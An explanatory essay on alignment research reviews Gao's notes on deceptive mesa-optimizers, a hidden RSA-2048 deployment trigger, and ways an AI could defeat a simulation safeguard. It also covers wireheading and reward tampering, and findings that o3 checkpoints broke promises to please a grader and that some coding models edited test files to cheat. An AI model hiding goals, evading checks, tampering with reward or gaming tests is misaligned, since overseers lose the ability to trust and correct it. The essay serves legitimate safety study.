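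A model with search can discover a deceptive plan that it never saw in training, but a model without search needs some other way to recognize that deception would be useful. Gao suggests that it could learn this from examples, since the training text is full of people deceiving each other, or that the habits that make a model good at steering might extend more naturally to deception than to corrigibility. *Deep Deceptiveness* argues similarly that if deceiving people would serve an AI's objectives, its general skills for exploiting useful facts about the world will tend to combine in ways that exploit this one, even if no single step looks deceptive. Both arguments make deception without search plausible, but neither indicates how often training would produce it.

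Gao still sees two differences between mesa-optimizers and other models. First, a search procedure has a shorter description than a huge pile of heuristics, so if training favors simple solutions, it may favor mesa-optimizers. Second, in unfamiliar situations, a pile of heuristics may lose both its abilities and its goal, while a search keeps working competently toward the wrong goal. Gao is tentative about the second difference and expects some heuristics to hold up well.

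Search is short to describe but slow to run, so a preference for speed can offset the point about simplicity. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a preference for fast computation generally works against deceptive mesa-optimizers. The post also reports that Evan Hubinger, a coauthor of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, disagrees about how this works out in practice. Gao later added to the seventh note that its main idea is basically the same as "mesa-controllers", a term from someone else's earlier post.

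### A network that learned to plan

In the same note, Gao guessed that GPT does little or no search and has a huge pile of heuristics, and that heuristics are probably all you need. Gao thought that people also do very little search and rely on intuition to make the most of it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues have since found planning in a network that nobody designed to plan (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a box pushed into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in search. It has three layers and goes through three rounds of computation before each move.

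The team trained linear probes, very simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict two things about each square from the agent's internal state: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Each probe had only 160 parameters, but they did far better than similar probes given only the board. The agent therefore represents its future moves internally, and the probes did not have to compute them.

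The decoded plans, drawn as arrows on the board, form paths from boxes to targets. The agent extends several paths at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and drops a route that turns out to be blocked. The team could make the agent form and carry out a different plan by altering its representations of these plans. This is the most important result because it shows that the agent uses the plans. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the agent's ability to play better when given extra time to compute.

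So training can produce something very like search when a task rewards it. The agent may not be a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, because Bush and colleagues' definition of planning does not require an explicitly represented objective. The case fits Gao's view that there is no sharp line between heuristics and search. It doesn't refute the guess about GPT, which is a different kind of network and was trained differently.

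Models trained to reason in text have made that guess less important. They can write down an approach, find a mistake and try another, so they can search by writing even if the network does little searching for any single word. One participant in *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes such reasoning as another algorithm running on top of the language model, and warns that it may generalize differently from the language model itself. For these systems, "heuristics" describes at most the individual steps. Search in text is easier to inspect than search inside a network, as long as the text reflects the real reasoning.

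### A trigger that no tester can produce

Gao's fourth note is about mesa-optimizers that deliberately hide their goals. Such a model behaves well in training, because people would change it if they noticed anything wrong, and pursues its own goal after deployment. Testing every possible input would rule this out, but that is impossible, and Gao considers approximating it with even a very good broad sample "fundamentally doomed".

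Penalizing bad behavior in the situations that tests cover could produce a model that never misbehaves, or one that misbehaves only outside those situations. Both have the same training loss. Gao gives two reasons why training might produce the second. The model might influence its own training to preserve its goal, or goals that imply deception might be easier to learn, since human values are complicated and simple approximations to them are wrong. Gao thought both reasons had a pretty good chance of being true.

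Gao's standard example of a situation outside *T* involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knew the primes when Gao wrote, but anyone given them could check them by multiplying. A model could behave perfectly until the two primes appear in its input, and no tester could produce that input. Gao admits that the example is contrived, but it stands for everything about the future that a model could use to detect that it is no longer in a test.

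Because the training losses are equal, tests can't rule out deception, but this doesn't show that training leads to it. Some critics object that deception helps a model only if it has goals that extend beyond training, and that training on text does little to produce such goals. Gao's argument is a strong reason not to rely on tests alone. As a prediction that training will produce deception, it depends on the two reasons, which Gao doesn't support with experiments.

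### What a simulation leaves out

People could keep checking the model after deployment by simulating the consequences of every action before allowing it. This stops a model that acts against them when it sees the primes, because by then the primes are known and the simulation can include them. But the check can miss an action that looks harmless now and disables the check for later. For example, the model might propose removing the simulator to save computing power. The primes never appear in any future that people can simulate, so the proposal seems to have only benefits. If the rules forbid this, the model could build a copy of itself without the safeguard. Gao first treated this as a failure of the trained model's goals, and later as a more general problem with training consequentialist systems.

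In the sixth note, Gao tries to repair the check. People only need to know whether an action *could* leave the world vulnerable, so they might simulate it with a dummy AI that turns hostile at a phrase they can produce, such as "chariots chariots". After simulating the action, they would show the dummy the phrase and see whether the safeguard still holds. This would expose a plan to remove the safeguard, but it would miss a complicated machine, built in the real world, that does harm only after the primes appear. If people insist on understanding every such machine, progress is limited by how fast they can do science. If everything the machine does must also pass the check, the AI can never change anything in the real world.

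A solution to ELK would help people find out whether a model's action leaves the world vulnerable, but the model may not contain that information. Gao first thought that even a weak optimizer, one that picks the best of a few options without any hidden aim, could easily reach vulnerable states by accident. Gao later withdrew this claim because, to reliably favor actions that lead to those states, the optimizer would need some internal estimate of the actions' consequences. People could then try to extract that estimate, which is again the ELK problem.

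Later theory makes part of this precise. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) in the real world, but *J*(π′) > *J*(π) in the model.

In an invented version of Gao's case, keeping the safeguard is worth 9 in both the simulation and reality. Removing it is worth 10 in the simulation but −1,000 in reality, so an agent that trusts the simulation removes it. The paper proves that if the agent can choose among all policies, including ones that change over time, any world model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking reverses the order of at least one pair, unless all policies have equal value in the model or in reality.

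That is less alarming than it sounds, since both policies might be mediocre and nearly equal in value. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent may plan, within which a relaxed version of the guarantee holds. This could protect against small errors that build up over many steps, but it offers little protection against Gao's machine, which does nothing wrong until long after the simulation has ended.

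## What to optimize: reward, Goodhart's law and human reflection

In the ninth note, *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, Gao asks whether an AI trained with rewards will interfere with the process that produces them. The note is a reply to *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

### The trash and the button

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a policy so that the policy gets more reward. Turner argues that this training doesn't usually produce a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Many people instead infer that a clever enough policy will want reward for its own sake.

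Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is processing the trash and the can, so the reward strengthens the routines for recognizing trash and putting it away. The robot may later learn how the button works, but no reward has ever strengthened a plan to press it. A robot that wants trash put away also has a reason not to press the button, because that would train it to press buttons instead. Turner thinks people usually avoid becoming addicts for the same reason.

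Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most of what people want is something else. In 2023 Turner added that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without a model that predicts the consequences of actions.

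Gao agrees that training doesn't by default produce policies that aim at reward. He also argues that if the agent's computer is part of the world it acts in, reward isn't a well-defined target. A policy could aim for a large number in a particular memory register, for a certain transistor to misfire, or for the training algorithm to pick it next. Each of these is a preference about a fact in the world, like a preference for clean floors.

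Turner concludes from this that wireheading was never a likely problem unless someone can explain why training would reinforce reward-seeking thoughts in particular. Gao replies that a policy can wirehead without having reward as its goal. Some possible policies bypass the reward function and set its output to a huge number, and no policy that leaves the reward function alone can score higher. A powerful enough learning algorithm should therefore tend to select policies that wirehead. Whether this happens depends on how powerful the algorithm is, how easy wireheading is, and which kinds of policy training favors. Gao treats the human brain the same way, with the reward circuitry as the algorithm and the rest as the policy. The policy usually overcomes the circuitry by keeping temptation out of reach, and addiction happens when it fails to predict the consequences of its actions.

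*Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?* (Africa and Ting) formalizes part of this by deriving conditions under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better for the agent than working on the task. For example, a summarizer might be able to raise its reward either by writing better summaries or by reporting higher scores for them.

One commenter doubted Gao's argument because an algorithm can only reinforce what the policy tries. If the robot never presses the button, the reward for pressing it can't affect training. The reply in the thread was that this assumes a weak algorithm. A stronger one might have its own model of the world and choose which policies to test, or steer the policy toward opportunities for reward that it had missed. The two positions are therefore largely compatible. Turner's argument is stronger for algorithms that make small changes to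 what a model already does, and Gao's is stronger for algorithms that search more widely.

### Four ways to get reward without doing the job

Part of the confusion comes from the word "wireheading", which people use for several different things. In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Gao separates four. Imagine a cleaning robot that gets reward when its camera sees no trash:

- In specification gaming, or reward hacking, it changes the world in a way that scores well but that its designers did not intend, such as pushing the trash under a rug.
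- In input tampering, it covers the camera. The tampered camera in ARC's vault belongs here too.
- In reward function tampering, it rewrites the program that scores the pictures.
- In wireheading proper, it leaves the program alone and writes a high number where the learning algorithm reads the reward.

Gao describes gaming as caring about the real world in the wrong way, and tampering with the reward function, tampering with the reward signal and wireheading proper as not caring about it. Even an agent that is separate from its environment, such as a program playing a board game, can game its reward. An agent can tamper with the function or the signal only if it can reach its own machinery. Wireheading proper is about as close as such an agent can get to maximizing reward.

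A commenter argued that one design solves the last three problems. The robot would predict the consequences of each plan and judge them by its current values. Covering the camera would leave more trash on the floor, so the robot would reject that plan. Another commenter replied that this depends on the robot's values. A language model supplying those values might rate "type this command and you will feel amazingly good" very highly. The design removes one incentive to tamper, but people still have to get the right values into the robot.

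### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. This question is close to the one that divides Turner and Gao. Since the grader usually rewards what the developers want, ordinary behavior doesn't show whether the model is following the developers or the grader.

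The team separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. For a style *f*, the measure is

The measure is how often the model uses *f* when the grader wants it and users don't, minus how often it uses *f* when users want it and the grader doesn't.

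A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how a model behaved, so the model could not copy the behavior from them. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe them or might realize it was being tested.

To check the method, the team trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

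The team then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training for OpenAI's o3 model. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, leadership or an invented EU law. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little during the run.

The most worrying result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The latest checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For the earliest checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In one transcript, the latest checkpoint recalled that leadership treats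 a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, and broke the promise.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that test their code, which in Gao's terms comes close to tampering with the reward function. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

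These results count against Turner's expectation that reward would remain a minor motive, but they don't refute the argument behind it. Turner had said that a model must already make some decisions because of reward before training can strengthen that habit. Language models can get the idea of a grader from their training text, and the o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in about 30% of transcripts in evaluations designed to bring that idea out. Turner had also said that a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-based thinking, and that the essay had not analyzed models that first learn from text. Both points apply to o3, which learned from text first and was then trained on a broad range of tasks.

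These models are also not reward optimizers by Turner's definition, since nobody offered them reward for leaving the task undone. A model might please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and the method cannot distinguish that from seeking approval for its own sake. Gao's account fits the results a little better, because the grader's approval is a fact about the world that a policy can aim for. But siding with the grader is much milder than seizing the reward register, and the o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks.

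### The best of 150 samples

Optimizing for an imperfect score can go wrong even if the model does not care about reward. It can happen just by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Gao measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022, in work outside the sequence.

Measuring overoptimization with people would have required a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the truth. They had the gold model compare pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

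They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the model, the team used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of its answers with those of the starting model. They defined *d* as the square root of this divergence and found that the gold score *R* follows

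*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The starting model scores zero. α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both must be fitted separately for each method.

Suppose, as an invented example, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-*n* sampling. The score peaks at *d* = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. At *d* = 4 it is back to zero, so the optimization has gained nothing. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. At the peak it equals 2² = 4, which gives *n* ≈ 147. It takes about 24 million samples to bring the score back to zero.

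The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. It peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at *e* ≈ 2.7 times that distance, while the best-of-*n* curve returns to zero at twice its own peak distance. The team warns against using *d* to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain.

The team chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance.

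Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart's law. If the proxy is the true score plus random noise, optimization partly selects for lucky noise. When noise and true score vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. The noise lowers α, but it cannot by itself make the true score fall. The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and keep rewarding length even when answers become absurdly long.

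Collecting new comparisons as the model changes should help with this second problem. If the team's formula holds in every round, splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, adds β*d* log *k* to the final score. The formula doesn't predict any improvement in α.

The experiment doesn't test the failures that worry Gao most in the notes. The gold model is correct by definition, so the curves don't show what happens when human raters are wrong, as with the papier-mâché tree. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the paper warns that its curves may not hold for models that can.

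*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, so leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. A quadratic in *d*, the form Gao's team used for best-of-*n*, fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall that both describe.

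Gao's team had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* = *d*² is the divergence that the optimizer may use, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*).

They derive this from a simple model in which every answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. The best of *n* answers is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average, and picking it produces a divergence of about log *n*, so the gain first grows with the square root of the divergence. But *M* comparisons contain information about at most 2*M* answers, so beyond a certain point the optimizer has no more information to use.

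The rule explains 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The safe amount of optimization also grows slowly, since *K* should increase in step with log *M*. Collecting more comparisons therefore helps, but it is an expensive way to make strong optimization safe.

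### People who redesign their own deliberation

If every available measure of what people want is a proxy, one response is to define the goal as whatever people would decide after thinking about it for long enough. Gao explores this idea in the eighth note, *Humans Reflecting on HRH*.

The note uses three ideas from earlier writers. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is, roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Gao treats it as what an AI should ultimately optimize. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary setup in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

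It would be convenient to define CEV as the output of a long deliberation. An AI could leave the deliberation undisturbed and then carry out its conclusion. Some people object that certain kinds of moral progress might not fit into any such process. Gao answers with a process that can replace itself. In round *k*, a person receives information about the world, *Wₖ*, and the previous round's utility function, *Uₖ*, which scores possible outcomes. They deliberate according to the current procedure, *Pₖ*, and produce an improved utility function and an improved procedure:

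(*Uₖ₊₁*, *Pₖ₊₁*) = *Pₖ*(*Uₖ*, *Wₖ*).

The people inside HRH may also run experiments, use computers or build aligned AIs to help. Gao claims this is the best achievable reflection process "up to constant factors". If you could think of a better one, the version of you inside HRH would think of it too and adopt it for the next round. The same goes for a better choice of person, starting point or protection against errors. Gao admits this may feel like cheating, but points out that we would have to use our present way of reflecting to come up with any alternative.

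The argument assumes that the people inside will think of the better process, recognize that it is better, and still be free to adopt it. The first assumption is reasonable in round one, when they know what we know. Later rounds are less certain. If the people in round three hand control to a charismatic leader who declares the matter settled, nobody will adopt the improvement that someone would have found in round ten.

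It is also unclear what "better" means. If each round is judged by the previous round's standards, two groups with different starting values could end up far apart while both consider every step an improvement. A single bad round could also do damage that later rounds never repair, so "up to constant factors" may not make sense here as it does for computing time.

Gao's argument shows that HRH *could* reach anything that people could reach by another method they can devise, because HRH could adopt that method. This answers the objection about moral progress, but it doesn't show that HRH would end up with the best result.

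Gao acknowledges that the process is not guaranteed to converge to human values, that nobody knows how to build anything like it, and that there may be better answers that people could never think of with any amount of help. Gao also had no way to get useful results before the process finished. One idea was to estimate its final output with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Letting the process interact with the real world is another problem, because its conclusion could then depend on what happened to it along the way.

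One commenter pointed out that people might, on reflection, prefer to produce something other than a utility function. This is easy to fix, since the first round could change the type of output. Another commenter said that not every such process has to have people delegate to the future. An appendix to ARC's ELK report discusses one in which people delegate to the past to form a self-consistent chain. HRH might be able to adopt this too, unless doing so requires arrangements made before the first round.

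A third objection, which matters more in practice, is that even a superintelligence would have only forecasts of the reflection's result, and any forecast is another proxy open to Goodhart's law. An AI that maximizes its forecast is therefore maximizing something other than CEV. The commenter concluded that until the reflection is finished, which may never happen, an AI should optimize only mildly, and optimize harder as its forecasts improve.

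The best-of-*n* curve gives some support to this advice. In the invented case above, stopping at *d* = 1 still gives 0.75, three-quarters of the maximum, and takes about six samples instead of 147. But nobody has measured α or β for forecasts of human values, so we don't know how mild the optimization would have to be.

Gao agreed that in practice one would want mild optimization, but "for purely aesthetic reasons" preferred to build a utility maximizer whose goal depends on a latent variable, which the AI cannot observe directly and has to infer. That variable would be whatever the reflection converges to, and the AI would estimate it with something like logical induction. Because the AI would treat its forecast as evidence about the goal, it would gain nothing by corrupting the forecast. The main obstacles Gao named are that nobody knows how to build such an AI and that the reflection might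 oscillate forever. The first obstacle includes a problem from the earlier notes, because people would have to point the AI at what the reflection *actually* concludes rather than at what would convince them it had reached a conclusion.
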